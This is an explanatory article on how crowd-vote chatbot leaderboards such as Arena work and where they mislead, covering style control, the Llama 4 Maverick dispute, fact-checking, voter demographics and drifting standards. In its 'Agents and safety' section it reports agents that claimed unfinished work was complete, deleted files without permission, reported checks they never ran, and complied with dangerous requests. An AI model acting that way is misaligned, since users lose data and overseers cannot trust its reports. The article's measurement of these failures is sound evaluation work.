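The 52% doesn't necessarily contradict the higher agreement that Chiang and colleagues found. Their sample paired a strong model with weak ones, and users and experts would have many more chances to disagree about closely matched models. We don't know which models were in Surge's sample, so we can't tell how much of the difference this explains. The two examples show that voters sometimes reward false answers, but they don't show how often this happens.

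### Style control

If voters reward length and formatting, a ranking might be able to subtract the reward. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced an adjustment called style control, partly to find out why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. It adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = (score of A − score of B) + c1 × length + c2 × headings + c3 × lists + c4 × bold text

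The calculation has three steps:

1. For each battle, LMSYS measures the length of both answers and counts their headings, lists and pieces of bold text.
2. For each feature, it subtracts B's amount from A's and divides the result by their total. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens then differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. It also rescales the four features so that their effects can be compared.
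3. It fits the model scores and the four coefficients, c1 to c4, to all the votes at once.

If models tend to win when they write more than their opponents and lose when they write less, the fitted coefficient for length is positive. Part of a long answer's win is then attributed to its length, which tends to lower the scores of models that usually write long answers.

Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249. On the rescaled measure, one extra unit of length raises an even chance of winning to 56%. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019, and one extra unit of any of these raises an even chance to less than 51%. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists.

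The adjustment moved several models by many places in the overall ranking.

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus more than adjusting for length alone, even though length had the larger coefficient. A feature changes a model's rank only if the model uses it much more or much less than its rivals.

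Style control can't separate the reasons longer answers win, because it combines them all in one coefficient for length. One model might show its working on a math problem and win because voters can follow the steps. Another might pad a trivia answer with three unnecessary paragraphs and win because it looks thorough. Both wins push the length coefficient up, and the adjustment then treats useful steps and padding alike. LMSYS itself noted that step-by-step reasoning could make an answer both longer and better.

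The same problem affects Scale AI's version of style control, which also adjusts for loading time. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth place to tenth. The fairer rank depends on whether the model's extra text helped users, which the regression doesn't measure. The correction can also be too small, because features it leaves out, such as flattery or a confident tone, still affect the score.

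Researchers could test this better with an experiment that shows some voters an answer and others the same answer with padding added. LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it planned randomized trials of length and formatting.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known dispute over a model built to please voters began when Meta released its open model Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Meta advertised an Arena score of 1,417, which ranked second, but the score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. Developers could download only the ordinary version. Meta had also tried 27 private variants on the site before the release. In an example from Surge AI, the experimental version responded to a question about the time with bulleted options, bold text and emojis instead of an answer.

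LMArena responded on 8 April with a statement that the software developer Simon Willison quotes at length (Willison, 2025). It released more than 2,000 battles so that the public could read the answers and see how people had voted. LMArena also faulted Meta for not making it clear enough that the model was customized "to optimize for human preference", and said it was updating its own leaderboard policies to keep evaluations fair and reproducible. It promised to add the ordinary version, available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and that version entered the ranking in 32nd place.

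The fall from second to 32nd is in one way better evidence than style control, because it compares two versions of the same model instead of many models that differ in many ways. It shows that a developer can gain a great deal on Arena by tuning for voters' tastes. We can't tell from it how much of the gain came from emojis, length or friendliness, or whether some of the changes made the answers more useful. The ordinary version also did poorly with different voters on Scale AI's site. In September 2025 it ranked last of 13 models there before style control and tied for last after it, though most of the other models were newer.

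The original style control didn't measure emojis or tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added both in 2025. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the tone of each chatbot's replies on a five-level scale from very negative to very positive, and the regression included tone and emoji count alongside the earlier style variables. With these additions, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok 3 dropped in the ranking, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

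Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, which Arena attributed to users who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and are disappointed if it stays polite. These users asked for a particular tone, so adjusting for tone removes useful information about whether the answer gave them what they wanted. As with length, these are correlations, and cheerful answers may also be better in other ways.

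### Checking the facts directly

In July 2026 Arena began to check the claims in answers directly. *Factuality in the Arena* describes an audit of about 130,000 battles from Arena's text ranking and 40,000 from its ranking of models with web search. Arena splits each answer into individual claims and keeps those it can check against web sources. AI search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena calibrates these estimates against claims it has already verified. The answer with the higher average probability wins the fact-check, and a wider gap counts as a stronger win.

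An answer that makes no claims can't lose, because it ties with an answer whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false. If neither answer contains a claim that Arena can check, the battle counts only as a vote.

The text answers contained five such claims on average, and 87% of the claims were true. That leaves about two false claims in every three answers, so voters had plenty of errors to notice. Yet across models, vote scores and fact-check scores had only a weak positive correlation. When Arena gave accuracy more weight, OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok models rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fell sharply.

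Users can now switch on a ranking that combines the two signals. Arena looks for scores that make the following total as small as possible, where w is the weight on accuracy:

(1 − w) × misfit to the votes + w × misfit to the fact-checks

The default for w is 0.25. With w at 1, a model could do well by refusing to answer, since it would never state anything false.

The audit is far larger than the earlier expert study, and it covers the kinds of questions that Arena's users ask. The weak correlation makes it hard to treat a high Arena score as a sign of accuracy. However, a correlation across models doesn't measure how often voters chose the less accurate answer in individual battles. Averaging the claims also gives a wrong date in an anecdote the same weight as a wrong dose of medicine. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* calls the checks "very pedantic" and notes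 that people may reasonably prefer a detailed answer that is 90% true to a very short one that is entirely true.

### Agents and safety

A web search can't confirm a model's claim that it ran a program's tests and they passed. Such claims matter more as people use models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a command line or a web browser. Since June 2026, Arena's Agent Arena has ranked agents without pairwise votes. Arena picks the model for each session at random, as in battles, and then compares each model's average results with the average across all models, counting each model equally. The first version combined five measures.

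| Measure | What Arena records | Depends on the user's opinion? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Whether the user's last click on a task is "approve" or "disapprove" | Yes |
| Praise or complaint | Whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaints | Yes |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the agent's fix after correcting it | Yes |
| Recovery from errors | How many more commands the agent needs after one of its commands fails | No |
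| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist | No |

Three of the five measures depend on what the user thinks, so they share a weakness with votes. Someone who doesn't notice a wrong formula in a spreadsheet may well approve it. Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, which makes such approval more likely. The other two measures are more objective but much narrower. Tool hallucination, for example, covers only invented tools, not false statements in general. Arena updated the measures on 18 November 2026.

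On 8 October 2026 Arena added the Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, it measures unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and newer generations did better than older ones. Even so, agents built on leading models deleted files without permission and reported checks they had never carried out, and a vote on the final answer could easily miss both problems.

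Votes are even less suitable for measuring whether a model refuses dangerous requests, because a user who wants help with a scam will prefer the model that helps. Even well-meaning voters often see no difference, and in HUMAINE about two thirds of the judgments on trust and safety were ties. *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a preview of a safety ranking for agents that Arena published on 3 December 2026. Arena selected 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each request five times to each of 15 models whose parameters anyone can download. The agents worked offline in a test environment, and other models judged whether the agents had helped.

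On average, the agents complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate at 3.6%, and M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese company MiniMax, had the highest at 44.2%. Over five attempts at each request, the average compliance rate rose to 28.8%. In 29.5% of cases, a model took some action before refusing. The preview covers no closed models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini.

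Replacing voters with AI judges also introduces new biases. In September 2026 Arena reported that language models acting as judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose them. Arena's AutoEval, introduced in July 2026 to score new models before enough votes arrive, still depends on voters because it uses reward models trained on earlier votes. If those voters favored long or confident answers, AutoEval may score such answers higher too.

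## Who votes and what they ask

Four choices determine which votes enter Arena's ranking: whether a person visits the site, what they ask, which two models the platform picks to answer, and whether the person votes after reading the answers. Any of these choices can favor some models over others. Researchers know about them mostly from the public vote records and the prompts. These records are large, but nobody asked the voters who they were.

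### Who comes to the site

Most visitors don't vote. LMSYS estimated that more than a million users had visited by March 2024, while the votes it had counted by January came from about 90,000 addresses. Some visitors came only to chat with a single model. LMSYS received 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day in that period, with spikes when it added models or updated the leaderboard, so some people visit when there is something new to try.

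In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, the most active 1% of voter identifiers cast 22% of the 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models. That is roughly 70 votes for each of about 4,000 identifiers, against an average of 2.5 for the rest. Because Arena counts votes rather than voters, a busy identifier has about as much influence as 28 ordinary ones. A busy identifier could belong to a single enthusiast or be shared by people on a university network.

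Regular voters also judge differently. The 6% of identifiers that appeared over at least a month cast 29% of the votes. Within the same calendar month, votes from identifiers that had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad". People may become harsher with experience, or harsh people may stay longer. Either way, seventy votes from one person are weaker evidence about the public than one vote each from seventy people, and a margin of error calculated as if every vote were independent will be too narrow.

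Who votes also depends on who recruits the voters. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind voting site that the French government has run since October 2024. By February 2026 the site had more than 300,000 visitors and 250,000 votes, and 89% of its prompts were in French. Schools and universities use it widely, and Pix, a national platform for digital skills, expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students during 2026. Education and science are the largest topics on the site, which Termignon and colleagues attribute partly to its use in teaching. They still think its users are more interested in AI than the general public is. They can't check this because the site requires no account and doesn't record age, occupation or level of education.

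### What they ask

The share of Arena prompts written in English has fallen. A chart in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) shows it dropping from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. The paper's text implies a smaller drop, with other languages rising from 23.9% to 43.5% over the same period, which would put English at about 76% and then 56%. In LMArena's data from mid-2025, slightly more than half of the prompts were in English.

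The other languages grew unevenly. Russian rose from 1% of prompts in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese jumped to 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a ranking for Chinese prompts, but was back at 6.2% by January 2025. A language's share had little to do with how many people speak it. According to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, the four most common languages in the 140k release were English, Polish, Russian and Chinese, so Polish was ahead of Spanish, Hindi and Arabic.

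*Who Defines "Best"?* sorted the prompts in the same release by topic, using a language model to describe each one in a few words, then grouping similar descriptions into 400 clusters and the clusters into 53 categories. Programming, software and AI made up about 30% of the prompts. The study takes this as a sign that software developers and AI practitioners are overrepresented. Singh and colleagues also write that Arena's users lean toward developers, but they cite a news article from September 2024. Neither source surveyed the voters. The claim is plausible, but students and hobbyists also ask for code, and developers may ask about other things, so the share of prompts about software or AI doesn't show how many voters work in those fields.

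The measured share of prompts in each category depends on which model labels them. LMArena's charts show a sharp drop in 2025 in the share of prompts that test whether a model follows detailed instructions, mostly because LMArena switched to a stricter language model for labeling.

Some kinds of prompts are rare or missing on voting sites. When Singh and colleagues examined Arena, it limited prompts to 12,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 words of English, so users could not paste in a long contract and ask which clauses were risky. Termignon and colleagues note that the French site may publish any prompt, which makes people reluctant to enter material from their jobs, and that the site therefore has few prompts about law, healthcare and internal administration. They also suspect that visitors to voting sites write shorter and simpler prompts than they would at work, because they are there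 to test the models.

### Repeated prompts

Repetition is the clearest sign of testing. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI company Cohere, had access to the prompts that Arena sent to Cohere's models. Among 197,217 single-turn conversations from November 2024 to April 2025, about 20% were duplicates or near-duplicates, peaking at 26.5% in March. Of the December prompts, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. Such repetition makes training on old Arena prompts more useful to developers.

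Arena's own researchers reported a more favorable result. In *How Many User Prompts are New?*, Dunlap, Lu and colleagues examined 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 and found that about 75% of each day's prompts resembled nothing from any earlier day. The other quarter did resemble an earlier prompt, so the two teams' results are closer than they sound. They are also hard to compare because the teams used different programs to turn each prompt into a list of numbers and measure how similar two lists are. The thresholds differed too. Singh and colleagues counted two prompts as near-duplicates above a similarity of 0.95, while Dunlap and colleagues used a minimum of 0.7, which they chose by reading examples.

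Dunlap and colleagues traced the repeats to three main sources:

- Greetings such as "hi", in various languages, made up 2.1% of the data.
- Some questions circulate because they used to trip up chatbots, such as how many r's there are in "strawberry", or whether 9.11 is bigger than 9.8.
- Many people put the same question to several pairs of models in a row. Leaving out repeats by the same user on the same day raised the share of unique prompts from 65% to 80%.

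These repeats don't all harm the ranking. Someone who puts one question to four pairs of models is running a small, consistent test, with the same question and judge each time. Trick questions are more of a problem because many arrive at once. Dunlap and colleagues found unusually many repeats in the week of 8 August 2024, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and many of them were about strawberries. In the public battle log, traffic rose from about 5,800 to 7,500 battles a day on 7 August, and "both are bad" votes jumped. The records don't show whether the release caused all of this, but the timing suggests that a big launch can change who visits, what they ask and how they vote within days.

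Even with Arena's limit on common prompts, the 140k release still has more than 1,000 bare greetings and 205 versions of the strawberry question.

### Whether they vote, and how carefully

A battle counts only if the reader votes, and people may be more likely to vote when an answer delights or annoys them. Suppose 100 people read answers from models A and B, and half prefer each. If 60% of those who prefer A vote, but 40% of those who prefer B do, A wins 30 of the 50 votes. That would put A 70 points ahead of B, even though readers like them equally well.

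To measure this effect, researchers would need data on abandoned battles, but the public releases contain only votes. The French site's totals give a rough idea of how often people abandon battles. Its users sent 600,000 prompts and cast 250,000 votes, or about 42 votes per 100 prompts. A conversation can contain several prompts but gets one overall vote, so the share of conversations that end in a vote may be considerably higher.

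People who do vote may not have read much of the replies. Two chatbots' replies to "hi" seldom differ much, yet *Who Defines "Best"?* found that voters picked a winner in 79% of the battles in the 140k release where the prompt was a greeting, compared with 72.5% in the release as a whole. The study calls such choices arbitrary. Some voters may really have preferred the friendlier greeting, but that preference is of little use in ranking chatbots.

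Votes on mathematics look more reliable. The study selected math prompts with a definite answer, had two language models check the chatbots' responses, and kept the 2,143 battles on which the checkers agreed. In 23% of these, one response was right and the other wrong, and voters chose the right one 74% of the time. They made the most mistakes on complex formulas and on calculations that needed precision, such as discounts, taxes and square roots. In another 67%, both responses were right, but voters still picked a winner more than half the time, so something other than correctness decided those votes.

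A site can also check its voters directly. In October 2026, *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) had the public compare ten chatbots trained by AI agents, with voting online and at COLM, a research conference on language models. The researchers counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers, and they dropped all votes from a browser if most of them failed this test. They also removed other noisy votes and any cast by the organizers. Of 1,685 votes, 1,291 (77%) passed. In a second round with retrained models, 1,319 of 1,444 (91%) passed.

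They also planted battles in which one answer was off-topic. Voters got 100 of 102 right in the first round and 161 of 167 in the second. This shows that people looked at the answers, but an off-topic answer is much easier to notice than a wrong number in the fourth paragraph. The checks also did not stop voters from preferring longer answers, which won 72% of decisive votes in the first round. A reading-time rule can also discard good votes, because a careful voter needs only a second to reject an answer in the wrong language.

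LMSYS described a different kind of check in 2024, which looks for voters who keep disagreeing with everyone else. For each vote, coded 1 for the second model and 0 for the first, it calculates

p = (1 + number of earlier votes on the same pair at least as high as this one) / (1 + number of earlier votes on the pair)

Suppose 9 of 99 earlier voters preferred the second model, and a new voter does too. Then p is 10/100, or 0.1, which is unremarkable. The test then combines the p-values from all of a person's votes using Ronald Fisher's method. Five votes with a p of 0.1 give −2 × 5 × ln(0.1), or about 23. If the person shared the crowd's preferences, a total that high would occur only about once in a hundred times. The test can expose a bot that votes for one company's models, but a sincere person with unusual tastes would also fail it. A strict filter would therefore make the crowd look more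 unanimous than it is.

### Which models they see

The draw of models is the only selection that the platform both controls and can record exactly, and it draws some models far more often than others. Singh and colleagues measured the share of each day's battles that included a given model. Between January and March 2025, this share peaked at 34% for models from Google and OpenAI, and at 3.3% for a model from the small company Reka. LMArena responded that it favors top models, whichever company makes them, to improve users' experience.

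The weights Arena uses to correct for uneven pairings don't account for the voter or the question, so they can't correct for a change in the questions after a model leaves the site.

Singh and colleagues simulated this case with four models and two types of task. Model B, for example, beat model D 90% of the time on one task but only 20% on the other. The first 1,000 battles came mostly from the task that suited B, and the next 1,000 shifted toward the task that suited D. When D was withdrawn halfway, it ranked lower than when it stayed to the end, and the other three models also changed positions. The win rates are invented, so the simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking but not how much it distorts Arena's. The same conditions do exist on Arena, where Singh and colleagues counted 205 of 243 public models that had almost stopped appearing in battles while the mix of languages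 was changing.

### The same person asks and judges

On Arena, the person who writes the question also judges the answers. This is an advantage because that person knows best what the question was for. Unlike a hired rater, someone who wants a eulogy for their uncle can tell which draft sounds like him.

The effect of the voter is hard to separate from the effect of the question. A model that does well on prompts in Polish may write better Polish than its rivals, or Polish-speaking voters may like its style, in which case they would also prefer it in English. Similarly, a model that wins on code may write better code, or people who ask for code may like its short answers.

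To tell these explanations apart, researchers need several people to judge the same answers, or the same people to judge answers to other people's questions. Arena's data contain very little of either. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) points out that each prompt in the 140k release yields a result for only one pair of models, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes that prompts almost never recur across pairs. Popular trick questions do recur, but the release's 53 models form 1,378 possible pairs, so even 205 strawberry questions leave most pairs without a vote.

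Huang and colleagues let visitors draw from a bank of questions, most of them taken from real conversations with chatbots. This lets many people judge answers to the same question, but they must guess what the person who wrote it wanted. A larger site could ask some voters to judge one pair of answers to their own question and another pair to a stranger's.

### Rankings by topic and language

The mix of questions can affect the ranking because models have different strengths. In LMArena's *Arena Explorer*, the rankings for creative writing and for puzzles and math differed significantly from the programming ranking. *Who Defines "Best"?* compared the overall ranking with the ranking in each of its 53 categories, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

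| Category | Correlation with the overall ranking |
|---|---|
| Applied engineering, home maintenance, servers and storage | over 0.93 |
| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 |
| Web frontend (the part of a website that users see) | 0.70 |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 |

None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax M1, 19th overall, came first in math, with 138 wins and 30 losses.

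Many smaller differences could be chance. A category with few votes has a noisy ranking, and noise alone lowers its correlation with the overall ranking. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calculated margins of error for the ranks of ten models from the same release. OpenAI's o3 ranked between fourth and seventh on five types of prompt, and those differences could be chance because any rank in that range falls within all five margins of error, one of which ran from second place to tenth. MiniMax M1's record in math is much harder to explain by chance.

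Moondra and colleagues found that votes differed more by language than by type of task. When only votes from one language family counted, the top five models overall moved by an average of 5 to 14 places. Grok 4, third overall, came last of 52 models for Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hausa. Rankings for single tasks predicted votes about as poorly as the overall ranking did. The small size of many language groups may explain part of this difference between language and task. The task labels are also broader than the 53 categories in *Who Defines "Best"?*, so a model's strength in data processing might not show up in the task rankings.

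### Reweighting the votes

If a company knows what its own employees ask, it can adjust Arena's results to that mix. This is called reweighting. For two models, the formula is

A's adjusted win rate = sum over all groups of (target share of the group × A's win rate in the group)

A group can be a topic, a language or a type of voter. Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B on 60% of coding prompts and 42% of all others. If 70% of the prompts are about coding, A wins 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 42% = 54.6% of the time. If 20% are about coding, A wins 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 42% = 45.6% of the time.

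| Share of coding prompts | A's win rate | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 54.6% | 32 |
| 44.4% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 20% | 45.6% | −31 |

The ranking of two models can reverse when the share of coding questions changes, even if the models and every voter's preferences stay the same. A site with many coding questions and an office with few can therefore get opposite rankings, each correct for the questions its own users ask.

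With more than two models, each vote gets a weight before the Bradley–Terry scores are fitted:

weight = group's share in the target mix / group's share among the votes

Reweighting the votes from 70% coding prompts to 20% means counting each coding vote as 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and each other vote as 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67. The result is less precise because it now depends mainly on the smaller group. With 1,000 votes, the margin of error on A's win rate grows from 3.1 percentage points to 4.5. A's original 54.6% is clearly above one half, but the adjusted 45.6% is not clearly below it, so 1,000 votes would not quite establish that the order flips in this example.

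*Who Defines "Best"?* includes a tool that does something similar. Users select topics, set the importance of each and see the ranking change. Ten people who had experience with AI models tried it in the study. A team building a tutor for teenagers could drop the programming prompts and give more weight to history and science. But the votes on the history answers would still come from Arena's visitors, not teenagers.

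Reweighting requires a record of the relevant trait for every vote. Arena's releases record the language and topic of a prompt but not the voter's age, country or occupation. Termignon and colleagues say the French site can't weight its votes either, because it lacks such data. HUMAINE recruits its voters and records these traits, so it can weight its results to match a census.

Weighting also needs enough votes in every group, and filtering can quickly leave too few. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) kept only the decisive first votes on single-turn conversations of moderate length from the 140k release, which left 65,636. Restricting these to English prompts left only three pairs of models with 100 or more battles. English is by far the largest language group, so a company that wanted results for legal questions in Portuguese would have almost no votes to weight.

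Reweighting can't correct for a group with no votes, because calculating its weight would require dividing by zero. Suppose that people who never visit Arena make up 10% of the population a company cares about, and that model A wins 52% of votes against model B among the other 90%. A's win rate in the whole population could then be from 46.8%, if the missing people all prefer B, to 56.8%, if they all prefer A. This range includes 50%, so the votes can't show which model the population prefers, however many the other 90% cast.

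Giving more weight to votes from an underrepresented group works only if the members who vote have similar preferences to those who don't. For example, a site might count each of its 200 votes from retired people ten times. But retired people who spend an evening testing chatbots may want different things from a chatbot than those who have never tried one, and the weights only make the testers' preferences count for more.

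## How voters' standards change over time

People often complain that a chatbot has become worse since they started using it. Sometimes the company has changed the underlying model, but the user's expectations may also have risen. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need blind votes on unchanged models over a long period, and Arena's public battle log contains them.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu used the log for this purpose in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. Of the log's 129 models, they kept 33 dated versions that companies publish as fixed and 73 open models whose parameters never change. They dropped the other 23 because names such as "Gemini Pro" can refer to different models from one month to the next. This left 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on 2,231 pairs of fixed models.

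### Comparing each pair with itself

The site-wide share of "both are bad" votes can be a misleading measure of voters' standards because the models on the site keep changing. Suppose voters reject both answers in 10% of battles between two strong models and in 30% of battles between two weak ones, and each pair meets equally often. The overall share is 20%. A month later the weak pair has left the site, and voters now reject both answers in 12% of the strong pair's battles. The overall share has fallen by 8 points even though voters have become harsher.

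To avoid this problem, Chen and colleagues fitted a regression that gives every pair its own baseline:

chance of "both are bad" = baseline of the pair + β × months since 1 May 2023

The baselines account for how good the two models are, so β reflects only how verdicts on the same two models change over time. The same regression was also run for ties, for decisive votes, and for how often the stronger model won a decisive vote. The last regression included only pairs of models whose ratings were at least 20 points apart.

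| Outcome | Average, whole period | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, January–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | 17.1% | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Decisive vote | 63.9% | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Stronger model wins a decisive vote | 66.7% | +0.13 | 0.00 |

The margin of error on the 1.71 is about 0.35 points either way. It would be less than half as wide if the calculation ignored events that affect all of a week's votes at once, such as a burst of news coverage.

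Voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024, and the typical vote was on a pair that stayed on the site for only about two months. The trend therefore comes from many short, overlapping records. Fourteen pairs allow a simpler check because each received at least 50 votes between May and October 2023 and at least 50 more between February and August 2024. Voters rejected both answers more often in the later period for all fourteen, and the average share of votes rejecting both rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

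### Absolute and comparative verdicts

Voters who choose "both are bad" make an absolute judgment, comparing the answers with a standard of what is good enough. A vote for A or B only requires comparing the two answers with each other. Over seven months in 2024, the absolute judgments became about 14 points harsher, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes changed by no more than 2 points.

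Votes for one model over another were less steady in 2023. The stronger model's share of these votes fell during the first months, at its lowest 9.4 points below its May level, then partly recovered and leveled off from December. This may not mean much, because few people voted in those months and they compared a small set of early models, but the evidence for stability applies only to 2024.

Researchers who study synthetic speech have seen the same split. Their listeners usually rate recordings from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). In *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2021) played recordings from nine competitions held between 2008 and 2020 to 304 new listeners. Within each competition, the systems kept nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.98, but the ratings typically differed from the original ones by 0.2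 to 0.8 points. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) had listeners rate systems from 2013 alongside modern ones, and the old systems scored a full point lower than they had in 2013.

Listeners in these experiments heard old and new systems in one sitting, so the drop may come from the immediate contrast. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023) found that a system's rating can fall when the test includes only strong systems. On Arena, however, voters who saw a strong model in one battle were no harsher in the next, and if anything were slightly milder. Their standards seem to have risen over weeks or months.

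Standards can also fall. According to *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024), average ratings on the freelancing site oDesk rose by one star in seven years. Uber and Lyft passengers have a reason to be generous because, according to the same paper, a rating below five stars can put a driver's job at risk. Arena voters judge chatbots, so they don't have this reason.

### Prompts, servers and the website

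Even for a fixed pair of models, "both are bad" votes could rise without any change in voters' standards. People might ask harder questions, a company might run the same model with different settings, or a new page layout might make the button easier to find. Chen and colleagues tested each of these explanations by repeating the regression with extra controls or on a subset of the votes.

| Possible cause | Votes or controls used | Rise per month | Margin of error |
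|---|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | Controls for language, code, math and difficulty | 1.63 points | ±0.3 |
| Harder prompts | Only easy, single-turn English prompts | 1.30 | ±0.3 |
| Harder prompts | Only prompts that many people repeat | 1.61 | ±1.9 |
| Changed settings | Only dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 | ±0.4 |
| Changed settings | Only models whose answers kept the same length | 1.16 | ±0.3 |
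| New page layout | Trend between the 11 major changes to the page | 2.61 | ±0.9 |
| New page layout | Trend between all 56 changes to the page | 1.03 | ±0.6 |

The mix of prompts changed over these months, but controlling for it barely reduced the trend. The controls are crude, however. A prompt tagged as complex in 2024 may be harder than one with the same tag in 2023, and the log doesn't contain the text. Together, the controls explain only 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair. By one calculation, hidden features of the prompts could cancel the trend only if they mattered far more than everything the log records. A better test would compare verdicts on identical prompts. The repeated prompts come closest to this, but there are too few to rule out a trend of zero.

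To look for changed settings, they measured whether each model's answers became longer or shorter against the same opponents. Only 8 of 40 models passed as stable. Llama 3 70B did not, because its answers grew by 5.9% a month. Its parameters never changed, so either its settings or the prompts must have. Among the stable models, the rejection rate rose more slowly, by 1.16 percentage points a month. But voters also rejected these models less often, in 11.9% of battles on average, so the monthly rise was about a tenth of the average rate, as in the full data.

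The tests of the page layout leave the most doubt about the size of the trend. They exclude any sudden jump that coincided with a change in the page's public source code and measure only the drift between changes. The estimated rise is 2.61 points a month with a few long periods and 1.03 with many short ones. The site itself may also have changed on different days from the code. The trend has the same direction in every test, but a rise of 1 point a month fits this evidence about as well as a rise of 2.

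### The same voters and new ones

Harsher newcomers could have replaced the site's early enthusiasts, so Chen and colleagues compared votes from the same voter identifier over time. Among the 24,508 identifiers that appeared over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes on a given pair of models rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. Among the 11,642 votes in which one identifier judged the same two models more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, with a margin of error of 1.3.

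The identifier stands for a network address, so the person behind it can change, as when one student leaves a university and another arrives. If every identifier were a random mix of visitors, comparing each identifier with itself over time would reproduce the overall trend of about 1.7 points. The rise of 1.90 points would therefore be expected either if individuals became pickier or if different people kept using the same addresses.

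Internet addresses are often shared or reassigned. PPC Land reported on a Stanford-led study in which 5% of client addresses produced more than half of all web requests. *Reasons Dynamic Addresses Change*, which used data from 2015, found 20 internet providers that give customers new addresses on a fixed cycle, typically a multiple of 24 hours. Many home connections, however, keep an address for more than a month. Dropping the busiest 1% of identifiers, where we expect the most sharing, left the rise at 1.83 points. Some of the rise probably comes from individuals, but we can't tell how much from the log.

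A separate comparison used only the first vote from each identifier. Again on the same pair of models, that vote was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later that the identifier first appeared. Newcomers in August 2024 were 11.6 points more likely to reject both answers than newcomers in May 2023. They had not learned this from voting on Arena, unless they were regulars whose address had changed. Such regulars could explain only a small part of the 11.6-point difference, because in any given month experienced identifiers were only about 2.6 points more likely than the rest to reject both answers.

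The first-vote comparison shows that the trend doesn't depend on following the same voters over time, but not that anyone changed their standards. People who discovered the site in 2024 may always have been more critical than those who found it in its first weeks.

### Correcting with fixed reference models

If voters become harsher toward all models at about the same rate, a platform can measure the change on some models and subtract it from the results of others. Suppose the share of "both are bad" votes in one model's battles rises from 20% to 26% in four months, while the share in battles between other models, which have not been updated, rises by 5 points. The corrected figure is 21%, so only 1 point of the rise is specific to that model.

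Chen and colleagues tried this on 18 fixed models that each had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated the monthly changes from pairs that did not include it and subtracted them from the verdicts on its own pairs. Before the correction, the average rise was 1.40 points a month, and a company watching its own figures would have concluded that 17 of the 18 models were getting worse. The correction reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a clear upward trend and one had a clear downward trend.

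The correction removes any change that the models share, whatever caused it. It would have worked just as well if harder prompts had hurt all 18 models equally, so its success is not evidence that the voters changed. It also requires the platform to keep old models in its battles after most users lose interest in them. Chen and colleagues suggest a stricter version in which voters judge a set of saved answers to saved prompts, which would hold the questions constant too. They also recommend publishing the uncorrected figures, because a company may want to know whether its chatbot satisfies people by today's standards.

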